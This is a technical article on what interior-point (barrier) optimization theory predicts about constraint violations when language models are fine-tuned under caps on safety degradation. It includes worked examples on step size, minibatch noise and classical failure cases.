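# What interior-point optimization theory predicts about constraint violations during neural network fine-tuning

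## Fine-tuning under a constraint, and what counts as a violation

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that already works, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. A company might tune a general language model to sort customer messages or solve school mathematics problems. Tuning changes the same internal numbers that produce the rest of the model's behavior, so improving the model on the new task can make it worse in other ways. Loss of safety is a much-studied example. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, cite findings that tuning can break a model's safety guardrails even when the new data contain nothing malicious.

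Developers may therefore want to limit the damage. Training then becomes a constrained optimization problem, in which the goal is to find the best value of one quantity while keeping others within bounds. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, are a standard way to solve such problems. They start inside the permitted region and approach its edge without, in theory, ever crossing it. The classical proofs assume exact calculations and carefully chosen steps, and neural network training rarely meets these conditions.

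### A cap on lost safety

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a developer has a language model and two datasets. One contains examples of the new task, and the other contains prompts paired with answers the model should keep giving, such as refusals of harmful requests. For each safety prompt, the developer computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the safe answer, which is small when that answer is likely. The degradation on that prompt is this loss minus the loss of the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The developer then minimizes the loss on the new task while keeping the average degradation at or below a cap ε. With ε = 0.05, the probability of a typical safe answer may fall by about 5% of its former value.

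In general form the problem is to

minimize f(θ) subject to c(θ) ≤ 0.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. A language model has billions of them. The function f is the task loss, and c is the average degradation minus ε. The constraint is c(θ) ≤ 0, and weights that meet it are called feasible.

Networks learn by some version of gradient descent. The gradient ∇f(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

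θ ← θ − η∇f(θ).

η is the step size, and the weights after a given step are an iterate. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. The estimate equals the full gradient on average but is somewhat off at any one step. A method that monitors a constraint also needs c(θ) and ∇c(θ), and in large-scale training it usually has to estimate these from a minibatch too.

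The slack s = −c(θ) measures how far a run is from violating the constraint. A run with a cap of 0.05 and a degradation of 0.03 has a slack of 0.02. Weights with positive slack in every constraint are strictly feasible. The multiplier λ measures how fast the best achievable task loss would fall if the developer loosened the cap. If λ = 2, raising the cap from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the best task loss by about 0.02. If the constraint does not hold the run back, λ is zero.

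Much of the classical theory also relies on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. If no small move from a point lowers such a function, that point is its minimum. Neural networks are nonconvex in their weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) identifies where convexity is lost in tuning by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own answers. The problem would have a convex structure if the developer could choose freely among all possible ways of assigning probabilities to answers. But the developer can choose only among those that a particular network can produce, and the problem is not convex in that network's weights.

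### Four families of methods

A barrier method adds to the task loss a term that grows without bound as the slack goes to zero, so it pushes the run away from the limit increasingly hard as the run approaches it. A penalty method adds a term that penalizes violations and is zero or small while the constraint holds. A primal-dual method alternates gradient descent on the weights with gradient ascent on the multiplier, so the multiplier rises during a violation and falls while there is slack. An augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty, which lets the penalty weight stay moderate.

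Of the four methods, only barrier methods are designed to keep the whole path inside the limit. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where interior-point methods are feasible methods by definition but the augmented Lagrangian is not.

Papers on fine-tuning often use "penalty" to mean the safety loss multiplied by a fixed weight. This term keeps pushing the safety loss down even when the model is well within the safety limit. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) distinguish this practice from classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations. They object that a fixed weight sets a trade-off between task and safety without stating the level that the model must meet. Without that level, there is strictly speaking no constraint for the model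 to violate.

### Which iterate, and on which data

A violation is the amount by which c(θ) exceeds zero. The value of c(θ) depends on the iterate and on the examples used to compute it, so "satisfies the constraint" can mean different things in different papers.

The strictest requirements apply to every iterate. Usmanova and colleagues study systems such as robots and factory machines, where trying a bad setting does immediate harm, so they require all iterates to be feasible with high probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, go further for language models. Their algorithm finds its update direction by having people judge answers from slightly altered copies of the model. They require those copies to be feasible too, because people may inspect, evaluate or even deploy a model that is still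 in training.

The case for requiring feasibility at every iterate is weaker in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Nobody talks to the model during the run, so a developer who releases only the last iterate can reasonably require feasibility for that iterate alone. Feasibility at every iterate is still useful in practice, because the developer can stop the run at any point and keep the current model.

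The weakest common requirement is that the constraint hold on average over the iterates. Many guarantees for primal-dual methods take this form. If c is convex, the weights averaged over the run violate the constraint by no more than the average violation, so the developer can release those weights. This argument fails for a nonconvex network, where the guarantee bounds only the expected violation of an iterate picked at random, not the violation of any particular model.

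Chen, Huang and colleagues measured how often individual iterates break a constraint when the average slack is close to zero. They ran a primal-dual method for 2,000 steps, with ten random seeds, on a small artificial problem with three constraints. They had chosen step sizes that brought the average slack as close to zero as possible. Over the second half of training, the average slack was close to zero, as the theory for that method predicts. Yet 66.6% of the iterates in the same runs broke at least one constraint.

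The choice of data matters just as much. During training, the algorithm measures the constraint only on minibatches. Suppose the degradation varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over ten random prompts then has a standard error of about 0.16, three times a cap of 0.05, so a single measurement is weak evidence of which side of the limit the run is on. The full training set gives a far steadier value but requires a pass through all of it. The developer ultimately cares about behavior on new prompts, which neither value measures. Ramirez and colleagues note that meeting a constraint on the training data does not in general guarantee meeting it on new data, and that penalties have the same weakness.

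An invented run of four steps, with a cap of 0.05, shows how the verdicts come apart. The entries are average degradations.

| Iterate | Minibatch | Whole training set | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 (final) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average over iterates | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.054 |

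On the training set, the run satisfies the constraint at the final iterate and on average, but violates it at iterates 2 and 3. On unseen data, it violates the constraint both at the final iterate and on average. The minibatch column shows a false violation at iterate 1 and no violation at iterate 2, where the true excess is largest. A method that reacts to minibatch readings would have corrected the harmless step but not the harmful one.

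The constraint also depends on how c combines degradation across prompts. An average can hide severe degradation on a few prompts. If one safety prompt in a hundred degrades by 4 and the others do not change, the average is 0.04 and the model passes. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, therefore impose the constraint on each example separately, and Entesari and Fazlyab cap the share of examples that degrade too far. A method can satisfy one of these constraints while violating another. Unless otherwise stated, c below is an average.

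### Why fine-tuning starts inside the limit

Barrier methods must start at a strictly feasible point, because the barrier term has no finite value at zero slack and the usual logarithmic barrier is undefined beyond the limit. Usmanova and colleagues assume that such a point is known, since without one even the first iterate might be unsafe.

This is often a serious obstacle when training from scratch. A network with random weights performs badly at nearly everything, so it violates a constraint that demands a certain level of performance. Somebody must first train it into the feasible region by other means. But in the artificial problem of Chen, Huang and colleagues, the starting policy picks its actions uniformly at random and still meets all three constraints, with slacks of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26.

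Fine-tuning under a relative cap has no such obstacle, because the model starts as the reference model. Its degradation is zero, c equals −ε and the slack is exactly ε, so a barrier method can start there without searching for a feasible point or estimating the slack. Each prompt's loss minus itself is zero, so a minibatch, the whole training set and any collection of unseen prompts all give the same value of c at iterate 0. These values can differ only after the weights change.

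The room that a slack of ε gives depends on the units of the constraint. In Entesari and Fazlyab's main experiments, c is a smoothed count of badly degraded examples, and the settings give a starting slack of 0.05. A rise of only 0.005 in the loss on every safety example would use it up.

The second of the two strategies that Chen, Shen and colleagues analyze caps the distance between the new weights and the old ones, and it has the same advantage. The distance is zero at the start, and the developer can compute it exactly at every step without any safety data. The constraint is also convex, which is rare with neural networks. But distance controls safety only indirectly, through how sharply the safety loss can change near the original weights. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, the distance cap also limited how well the model learned the new task more than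 a term on the safety loss did.

The favorable start disappears in two situations, the first of which is when the cap is zero. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), a method for learning a series of tasks in turn, requires that the loss on earlier tasks not increase at all. The starting model is then feasible but not strictly feasible, so a barrier method cannot start from it. Allowing even a small increase in the loss avoids the problem.

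In the other situation, the model must meet an absolute threshold, regardless of how it behaved before tuning. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a widely used method for tuning language models with a multiplier, required the average harmfulness score of the model's answers to stay below a fixed value. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, and human labelers judged 53.08% of its answers on the evaluation prompts harmful. The second and third rounds of tuning tightened the threshold from 0 to −3. Such a starting model may well be infeasible, meaning that it violates the constraint before tuning begins. A primal-dual method can still start there and use the multiplier to move the model toward the threshold, whereas a barrier method needs a separate first phase to find a feasible starting point.

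Barrier methods can sometimes be used with an absolute threshold. Chen, Huang and colleagues used such a threshold in their language-model experiment and started with a slack of about 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 5. However, they had set the few trainable weights in advance to shift the model toward safer answers.

A relative cap preserves whatever the reference model does, including its faults, so it is not always better than an absolute one. Before fine-tuning on the new tasks, Entesari and Fazlyab's safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the harmful test prompts, as judged by an automatic classifier. A run from that model could respect its relative cap at every iterate and on every dataset and still end with an unsafe model. Barrier theory can limit only how much worse the model gets than its reference.

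Even that limit is guaranteed only at iterate 0. Every later step is finite and can cross the boundary, however steep the barrier was where the step began. The algorithm also estimates its distance from the boundary using minibatches. Entesari and Fazlyab's method corrects each update to keep the model feasible, but they note that its guarantee requires exact constraint values and gradients, and that sampling noise can lead to violations. Ramirez and colleagues warn that solvers lose their global convergence guarantees on nonconvex problems and may oscillate or diverge. The question for barrier methods and their alternatives is which guarantees still hold under noise, finite steps and nonconvexity, at which iterates and on which data.

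## What exact interior-point theory promises

When the loss, the constraints and their gradients are exact, classical interior-point theory gives definite numbers to compare noisy runs with. It also treats staying within the constraints and ending near the lowest loss they allow as separate guarantees, though the two are easily confused.

### The log barrier and the slack it leaves

For constraints c₁(θ) ≤ 0, …, c_m(θ) ≤ 0, a barrier method drops the constraints and minimizes

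φ(θ) = f(θ) − μ Σ log(−c_i(θ)).

The slack of constraint i is s_i = −c_i(θ), and the slope of its barrier term, −μ log s_i, has size μ/s_i. With μ = 0.001, that size is 0.02 at a slack of 0.05 and 1 at a slack of 0.001. A barrier with a small μ therefore barely changes the loss until a slack is close to zero.

At a minimizer of φ the gradient is zero. The gradient of −μ log(−c_i) is (μ/s_i)∇c_i, so the condition is

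∇f(θ) + Σ (μ/s_i) ∇c_i(θ) = 0.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum, look almost the same. They require multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 with ∇f + Σ λ_i∇c_i = 0, every constraint to hold, and λ_i s_i = 0, so any constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero. Curtis, Jiang and Wang (2024) compare the two systems in *Single-Loop Deterministic and Stochastic Interior-Point Algorithms for Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization*. With λ_i = μ/s_i, a minimizer of the barrier objective meets all the KKT conditions except the last, since λ_i s_i equals μ instead of zero.

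This gives the theory's first prediction about violations. Rearranging λ_i = μ/s_i gives

s_i = μ/λ_i.

As μ falls, the implied multiplier of a constraint that prevents a lower loss normally approaches the true multiplier, so the slack is about μ divided by the true multiplier. If degradation is capped at 0.05 and the true multiplier is 2, then with μ = 0.01 the slack is about 0.005 and degradation settles near 0.045. Cutting μ to 0.001 raises degradation to about 0.0495. The solution approaches the cap from inside but does not reach it for any positive μ.

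The formula applies only when the multiplier is positive. Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002), in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, use the term "null multiplier" for a constraint that has zero slack and a multiplier of zero at the optimum. This happens when the unconstrained minimum lies on the boundary, as in minimizing ½(θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ 1. The barrier solution then has a slack of √μ, which is 0.1 at μ = 0.01, ten times the slack that a multiplier of 1 would give. If the unconstrained minimum lies well inside the limit, the slack stays well above zero as μ shrinks, and μ/s goes to zero. So if a run has settled at a minimizer of φ with a slack much larger than μ, the cap is raising the task loss only slightly.

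### How much loss the barrier gives up

Keeping some slack costs some task loss. For convex problems, the cost is at most mμ, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let θ_μ minimize φ, let f and all the c_i be convex, and fix λ_i at the value of μ/s_i at θ_μ. Define

L(θ) = f(θ) + Σ λ_i c_i(θ).

L is a sum of convex functions with positive weights, so it is convex. By the stationarity condition its gradient is zero at θ_μ, and a convex function with zero gradient at a point has its minimum there. For any feasible θ, each term λ_i c_i(θ) is zero or negative, so

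f(θ) ≥ L(θ) ≥ L(θ_μ) = f(θ_μ) − Σ λ_i s_i = f(θ_μ) − mμ.

The last step holds because each of the m products λ_i s_i equals μ. So no feasible weights have a loss more than mμ below that of θ_μ. The textbook chapter *Interior-point methods* gives this argument and concludes that the developer can choose the accuracy in advance, without knowing the best loss. With one constraint, μ = 0.01 guarantees a loss within 0.01 of the optimum. With a separate constraint for each of 10,000 examples, following the approach of Hounie and colleagues, the same guarantee requires μ = 0.000001.

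A problem with a single weight shows both results at work:

minimize ½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1.

Without the constraint the answer would be θ = 2. With it, the answer is θ = 1, where the loss is 0.5. The gradient of the loss there is −1 and that of the constraint is 1, so λ = 1. The barrier objective is ½(θ − 2)² − μ log(1 − θ). Writing s for 1 − θ turns its stationarity condition into −(1 + s) + μ/s = 0, or s² + s − μ = 0, and the positive root is

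s = (−1 + √(1 + 4μ))/2.

| μ | Slack s | Implied multiplier μ/s | Loss above the optimum | Bound mμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.809 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0916 | 1.0916 | 0.0958 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.0099 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1.0010 | 0.0009995 | 0.001 |

The predicted slack, s ≈ μ/λ, is too high by about 9% at μ = 0.1 and by 1% at μ = 0.01. The prediction is poor at μ = 1 because the barrier then holds the solution far from the boundary, where the implied multiplier differs a good deal from the true one. The loss bound is nearly tight in this example, so no sharper general bound is available for one constraint.

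### What keeps the steps inside

The minimizers θ_μ for all positive μ form a curve called the central path, which leads to the constrained optimum as μ goes to zero. *Interior-point methods* describes each point on the path as a place where forces cancel. The loss pulls the weights in the direction that reduces it, and each constraint pushes them away from its boundary. Lowering μ weakens the push, so the balance point moves closer to the boundary.

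Minimizing φ directly with the final, tiny μ is hard because the curvature of φ then changes abruptly near the boundary. The barrier method therefore starts from a strictly feasible point with a moderate μ, minimizes φ, divides μ by a fixed factor and restarts from the last minimizer. It stops when mμ is below the desired accuracy. The chapter recommends factors of about 10 to 20, and the intermediate minimizations need not be exact.

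Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick worked out much of this theory in the 1960s. As Forsgren and colleagues recount, nearly all researchers had given up on barrier methods by the early 1980s, largely because the curvature of φ near the solution becomes enormous in some directions and stays moderate in others. Interest returned after 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar announced a fast method for linear programming that turned out to be formally equivalent to a log-barrier method. Later analysis showed that the uneven curvature almost never harms Newton's method, the usual way of minimizing φ. Plain gradient descent, which does not correct for curvature, has much tighter limits on its step size.

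Newton's method fits a quadratic function to φ at the current point, using the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and moves to the minimum of that quadratic:

d = −(∇²φ)⁻¹∇φ.

The quadratic is finite everywhere, including beyond the limit where φ itself is undefined, so its minimum can be infeasible. In the one-weight example, suppose the run has found the central point for μ = 0.1, with slack 0.0916, and lowers μ to 0.01. The gradient of the new φ is −0.982 and the second derivative is 2.19, so the Newton step has length 0.448, almost five times the slack. The step would end at θ = 1.357, a violation of 0.357, even though the run started on the central path and every number in the calculation was exact.

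The usual protection is the fraction-to-the-boundary rule. It shortens the step to αd, with the largest α ≤ 1 that satisfies

s_i(θ + αd) ≥ (1 − τ) s_i(θ) for every i,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1, often close to 1. A single step may use up at most a fraction τ of any slack. With τ = 0.9, the rule cuts the step in the example so that it ends at a slack of 0.00916. The next Newton step, which needs no cut, moves to a slack of 0.00985, already close to the target of 0.0099. If the constraint is nonlinear, the algorithm has to compute c at the proposed weights to apply the rule, usually by trying a step and halving it until the test succeeds.

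For some barriers, theory gives a safe step length without such trials. A barrier h is self-concordant if, along every direction u, its third derivative is at most twice its second derivative raised to the power 3/2:

|D³h(θ)[u, u, u]| ≤ 2 (D²h(θ)[u, u])^(3/2).

The curvature then changes little over a step that is short when measured by that curvature. For h = −log s in one dimension, the second derivative is 1/s² and the third has size 2/s³, so the condition holds with equality. The natural measure of a step of length u is u/s, the share of the slack that it uses up. In general, every point within distance less than 1 of an interior point, measured by the barrier's Hessian there, lies inside the feasible set. These points form the Dikin ellipsoid, and Dvurechensky and Staudigl (2024) use this fact in *Barrier Algorithms for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization*.

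Self-concordance also gives a bound on the number of Newton steps. The *Convex Optimization* lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel derive a total of order √m log(mμ₀/ε) steps to reach accuracy ε from an initial barrier weight μ₀, and report that the number is in the tens in practice. The bound covers linear and convex quadratic programs, among others. The slides add that the barrier method still works without self-concordance, but the bound no longer applies.

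Feasibility at every iterate therefore comes from controlling the step length. Points on the central path are feasible, but the iterates need not lie on it. The barrier's growth affects the direction of a step and gives the algorithm a reason to reject one that ends too close to the limit. The barrier alone does not guarantee feasibility if the algorithm takes every proposed step without checking it.

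### Without convexity, the limit holds but the optimum may be missed

Self-concordance gives a safe step length only for convex feasible sets, but the fraction-to-the-boundary rule works without convexity, and so does a simpler step length based on how fast the constraints can change. Hinder and Ye (2018) use it to prove feasibility in *Worst-case iteration bounds for log barrier methods for problems with nonconvex constraints*. If moving the weights by a distance r changes no c_i by more than L₀r, then a step no longer than the smallest slack divided by 2L₀ leaves at least half of every slack. If every step obeys this limit, all later iterates are strictly feasible too, and the functions don't need to be smooth in any other way. L₀ is hard to know for a neural network. Without it, the algorithm must check the constraint at each proposed point, which is just as safe if the values are exact.

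The optimality proof does need convexity, which is why a zero gradient made θ_μ the minimum of L over all θ. In a nonconvex problem, θ_μ may be only a local minimum or another stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, and the mμ bound is no longer guaranteed. If the constraint in the example were θ² ≥ 1, which excludes only the values between −1 and 1, the unconstrained optimum θ = 2 would be feasible and have zero loss. But a run that started at θ = −2 and moved in short steps could not cross the excluded gap. It would settle just below θ = −1, where the loss is about 4.5, no matter how small μ was.

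The slack prediction still holds in this example. At θ = −1 the gradient of the loss is −3 and that of the constraint 1 − θ² is 2, so λ = 1.5, and the barrier solution at μ = 0.01 has a slack of 0.0067, matching the predicted μ/λ. But λ measures how fast the loss falls as the constraint is relaxed only near θ = −1. A developer watching the run would see a satisfied constraint and a sensible multiplier, and could not tell from either that a much better solution existed.

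The exact theory for nonconvex problems therefore bounds the number of steps needed to reach an approximately stationary point. Hinder and Ye assume a strictly feasible start and smooth first and second derivatives. Their main algorithm repeatedly minimizes a quadratic model of φ within a small ball that shrinks as the implied multipliers grow, which happens as the run nears the boundary. The number of steps is at most proportional to μ^(−7/4), so lowering μ tenfold multiplies the worst case by about 56. For convex problems that meet some further conditions, the algorithm comes within ε of the optimum in a number of steps that grows roughly as ε^(−2/3).

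When the algorithm stops, each product λ_i s_i lies between μ/2 and 3μ/2. The relation λ_i s_i = μ therefore also holds to within 50% for nonconvex constraints, at least with the multipliers that the algorithm computes.

Hinder and Ye's algorithm is guaranteed to find only approximate Fritz John points, which satisfy a weaker version of the KKT conditions in which the loss may drop out of the stationarity equation. With one constraint, this happens where c = 0 and ∇c = 0, meaning the degradation is exactly at the cap and no small move changes it to first order. The run may stop near such a point regardless of the task loss, with an implied multiplier that grows without bound as μ falls. A constraint qualification rules this out by requiring that, near the boundary, at least one direction increases the slack of every nearly violated constraint.

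For gradient descent, the method closest to neural network training, Hinder and Ye obtain a bound of order μ^(−3) if the step size shrinks suitably near the boundary. With a constant step size, the worst case is of order μ exp(1/μ). Going from μ = 0.1 to μ = 0.01 raises the first figure a thousandfold and the second by a factor of more than 10³⁸. The second grows so much faster because a constant step small enough to be safe next to the boundary is far too small everywhere else. This worst case assumes that a run may start extremely close to the boundary, which a run that begins at the reference model does not do. Hinder and Ye call their algorithms impractical because they require constants like L₀ that nobody knows in advance.

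Dvurechensky and Staudigl get better rates by assuming more about the constraint. The loss may be nonconvex, but the feasible set must be convex and have a known self-concordant barrier. Their first-order method needs on the order of ε^(−2) steps to reach an ε-approximate stationary point, and their second-order method needs on the order of ε^(−3/2). These match the best possible rates for unconstrained nonconvex problems. The first-order method estimates the smoothness of the loss as it runs. Each step of either method stays within the Dikin ellipsoid, so every iterate is feasible, but Dvurechensky and Staudigl did not test the methods in experiments.

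A cap on the distance between the new weights and the original weights θ₀ meets these conditions. It confines the weights to a ball of radius r around θ₀, and −log(r² − ‖θ − θ₀‖²) is a self-concordant barrier for that ball. Dvurechensky and Staudigl's method must start near the point where the barrier is lowest. Finding that point usually takes a separate calculation, but here it is the center of the ball, which is the reference model. The strongest exact guarantee for nonconvex losses therefore applies to the distance cap that Chen, Shen and colleagues analyze. It does not apply to a cap on average degradation, because degradation is a nonconvex function of the weights.

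### The Wächter–Biegler counterexample

Much interior-point software does not require a feasible starting point. It gives each constraint a separate positive slack variable w_i and requires w_i = −c_i(θ) to hold only by the end of the run. *A Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method for Nonlinear Programming* (Tits, Wächter and colleagues, 2002) calls methods of this kind "infeasible" and those that satisfy the inequality constraints at every iterate "feasible". In an infeasible method, the fraction-to-the-boundary rule keeps w_i positive, but the actual constraint can be violated throughout the run.

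These methods can also fail to find a feasible point. Wächter and Biegler (2000) showed this with a small, well-posed problem in *Failure of global convergence for a class of interior point methods*. In *Interior-Point Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear Programming*, Benson, Shanno and Vanderbei (2000) tested a version that minimizes θ subject to θ² ≥ 1 and θ ≥ 1, starting from θ = −2. The solution is θ = 1. LOQO, a widely used interior-point program, stopped making progress after 10 iterations at θ = −1.127, with both slack variables below 10⁻⁹. That point violates the second constraint by more than 2.

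The failure comes from the linear approximations in Newton's method. At θ = −2, the second constraint requires a move of at least 3 to the right. The slope of θ² there is −4, so the linear approximation predicts that a move of 3 takes the slack of the first constraint from 3 to −9, although the true value of θ² − 1 after that move is 0. At every negative θ, no step satisfies both linearized constraints with nonnegative slacks, so a full Newton step would make at least one component of w negative. The algorithm shortens each step to keep w positive, and the steps eventually become so short that the run stalls. Wächter and Biegler proved that the limit points of such runs are neither feasible nor stationary for a measure of the violation, which means the algorithm stops where it could still have reduced the violation.

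The counterexample applies to methods that use slack variables, follow directions that satisfy the linearized equations, and adjust the step only by shortening it. Tits and colleagues describe the problems at risk as those with at least two equality constraints and more constraints in total than variables. In slack form, m inequality constraints on n weights become 2m constraints on n + m variables, so the second condition holds only when there are more inequality constraints than weights. A language model with a handful of caps has far fewer constraints than weights, although two constraints with directly opposed gradients could create the same conflict.

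Researchers found several ways to fix this failure. Benson and colleagues raised slack variables that had become too small, after which LOQO solved the problem in 21 iterations. They also discussed limiting the step before computing its direction, and using a modified barrier that lets slack variables temporarily become negative. *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm* (Wächter and Biegler, 2004) describes the program IPOPT, which includes a restoration phase for reducing constraint violations. Tits and colleagues used a penalty term to extend a feasible method to equality constraints, and proved that the resulting method avoids the failure under mild assumptions.

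Fine-tuning under a relative cap starts strictly feasible, so a developer can use a feasible method from the first step without separate slack variables. An absolute threshold that the starting model does not meet is riskier, because a first phase must search for a feasible start. For a nonconvex network, no exact theory guarantees that this phase ends at a feasible point, even if one exists.

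## What finite steps and minibatch noise do near a barrier

Exact interior-point runs stay feasible because the algorithm checks the length of every step against exact constraint values. Network training usually fixes the step size in advance, takes every step without checking it, and measures everything on minibatches. We can calculate the consequences for the single-weight problem of the previous section, which minimizes ½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1. Its multiplier is 1, and at μ = 0.01 the barrier solution has a slack of 0.0099.

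### How long a step the barrier allows

Close to a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/h. The task loss in the example has curvature 1, so without the constraint any η below 2 would work. The barrier adds μ/s², which is 102 at the barrier solution. The total curvature is then about 103, so the limit on η drops to 0.019.

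For a general constraint, the Hessian of −μ log s is

(μ/s²) ∇c∇cᵀ + (μ/s) ∇²c.

At the barrier solution s = μ/λ, so the two coefficients become λ²/μ and λ. The second stays moderate as μ falls. The first grows without bound, but only in the direction of ∇c, and it limits plain gradient descent to roughly

η < 2μ/(λ²‖∇c‖²).

A tenfold cut in μ therefore requires a tenfold smaller step size. The required step size also varies inversely with the square of the multiplier, so a cap that strongly limits improvement in the task loss needs much shorter steps than one that barely affects it.

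Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2024) use a similar calculation to set step sizes in *A Stochastic-Gradient-based Interior-Point Algorithm for Solving Smooth Bound-Constrained Optimization Problems*, where the constraints are upper and lower bounds on individual variables. When every slack is at least s_min, they bound the curvature by ℓ + 2μ/s_min², where ℓ is the bound for the task loss alone, and make the step size inversely proportional to this total. The curvature has no finite bound over the whole feasible region, so their algorithm has to keep each iterate at least a prescribed distance from the boundary.

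A step size above the stability limit does not always cause a violation. In the example, an exact step changes the slack from s to s − η(1 + s) + ημ/s. The smallest possible new slack, over all starting slacks, is 2√(ημ(1 − η)) − η, which is positive if η is below 4μ/(1 + 4μ), or 0.038 at μ = 0.01. With η = 0.03, the slack never settles under exact steps, but no step brings it below 0.004. With η = 0.05, an exact step from a slack of 0.023 violates the constraint by 0.006.

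*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proves that minibatches can make stochastic gradient descent unstable at a step size η that the full-data curvature would allow. Training is unstable when the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches, exceeds 2/η by a small margin, even if the full-data curvature is below 2/η.

### How much slack the noise requires

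Now suppose that each gradient measurement has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, while the slack is still exact. At the barrier solution the true gradient is zero, so the step is entirely noise. With η = 0.01, the step has a standard deviation of 0.01 and has about a 16% chance of moving more than 0.0099 outward, which would cross the boundary. A run that hovers around this point would usually cross within a few dozen steps.

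With η = 0.001, the same crossing requires an error of 9.9 standard deviations, which practically never happens. The run drifts away from the barrier solution, but the barrier's push makes up for much of the lost slack. Even from the least favorable slack, about 0.003, a crossing requires an error of 5.3 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in 20 million per step. A run of 10,000 steps therefore has at most about a 0.05% chance of any violation.

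In a network, let σ be the standard deviation of the gradient noise along the direction of ∇c. One step then changes the slack by a random amount with standard deviation η‖∇c‖σ, and the run is safe only if the slack is several times larger than that. With s = μ/λ, the condition becomes

μ ≫ ηλ‖∇c‖σ.

A longer run needs a larger margin between the barrier solution and the constraint. If the margin is three standard deviations of the step noise, each step from the barrier solution has a 0.13% chance of crossing the constraint, which gives about 13 crossings in 10,000 such steps. At five standard deviations, the chance is about one in 3.5 million per step.

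Because σ falls with the square root of the batch size, a developer who cuts μ tenfold can restore the old margin with a tenfold smaller step size or a hundredfold larger batch. But a larger batch doesn't change the curvature limit, which also falls tenfold, so beyond some point only a smaller step size helps.

These figures are based on normally distributed noise, and occasional extreme minibatches would cause more crossings. Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues instead assume that the gradient error never exceeds a known bound, which a developer tuning a language model does not have.

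### What happens after a crossing

Outside the limit, log s is undefined, but the formula μ/s for the barrier's slope still gives a number. That number has the wrong sign, so the barrier pushes the weight further out instead of back. At θ = 1.005 and μ = 0.01, the slack is −0.005 and the formula gives a gradient of −0.995 − 2 = −2.995. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 then moves the weight to 1.035, so the violation grows sevenfold in one step. Later steps continue outward until the run settles near θ = 2.01, slightly beyond the unconstrained minimum.

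Software may not stop such a run. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, the gradient of a function outside its domain is arbitrary. Most functions give a gradient of "not a number" there, but the documentation lists log(−1) as an exception. The loss would then be undefined while the gradient looked normal, so a training loop that never checks the loss would continue.

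The usual fix is to replace the steepest part of the barrier with a straight line. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a barrier whose slope is μ/max(s, δ), where s is the slack and δ is a small constant. The slope stops growing once the slack falls below δ, and its sign still moves the weight back toward the feasible region after a step crosses the boundary. With δ = 0.005, the slope at θ = 1.005 is 2, and the next step brings the weight back to 0.995.

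The largest slope, μ/δ, has to exceed the multiplier λ, so δ must be smaller than μ/λ, the slack that the barrier would normally leave. With δ = 0.02, the slope never exceeds 0.5, so the task loss pushes the weight to θ = 1.5, where the run settles. A very small δ makes the slope too steep. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) switches to the straight line at a slack of μ², where the slope is already 1/μ. At θ = 1.005 and η = 0.01, that slope of 100 would move the weight back to about 0.015, far from the solution. Either way, the method now allows violations and corrects them afterwards, as a penalty does.

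### Safeguards and what they need to know

A line search halves a trial step until φ has fallen enough, so it needs accurate values of both the loss and the slack. If the gradient is 0.1 and the trial step has length 0.01, the expected drop in φ is about 0.001. An error of 0.05 in the measured loss would hide that drop.

Dezfulian and Wächter (2024), in *On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods for Bound-Constrained Nonlinear Optimization Problems*, keep the line search but relax its test. Their algorithm accepts an apparent rise in φ of up to slightly more than twice the largest possible error in the loss, because one of the two measurements might be too low and the other too high. The user has to know that largest error. Their constraints require variables to be positive, so the slack is the variable itself and the algorithm can compute the barrier term exactly, a property they call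 crucial. For noisy nonlinear constraints, Curtis, Dezfulian and Waechter (2025), in *An Interior-Point Algorithm for Continuous Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization*, assume known error bounds for the loss, the constraints and the gradients of both. Their algorithm does not keep every iterate feasible.

Using the same minibatch before and after a trial step cancels part of the error in the estimated change in slack. The error in the slack itself remains, and whether the new weights are feasible depends on the slack.

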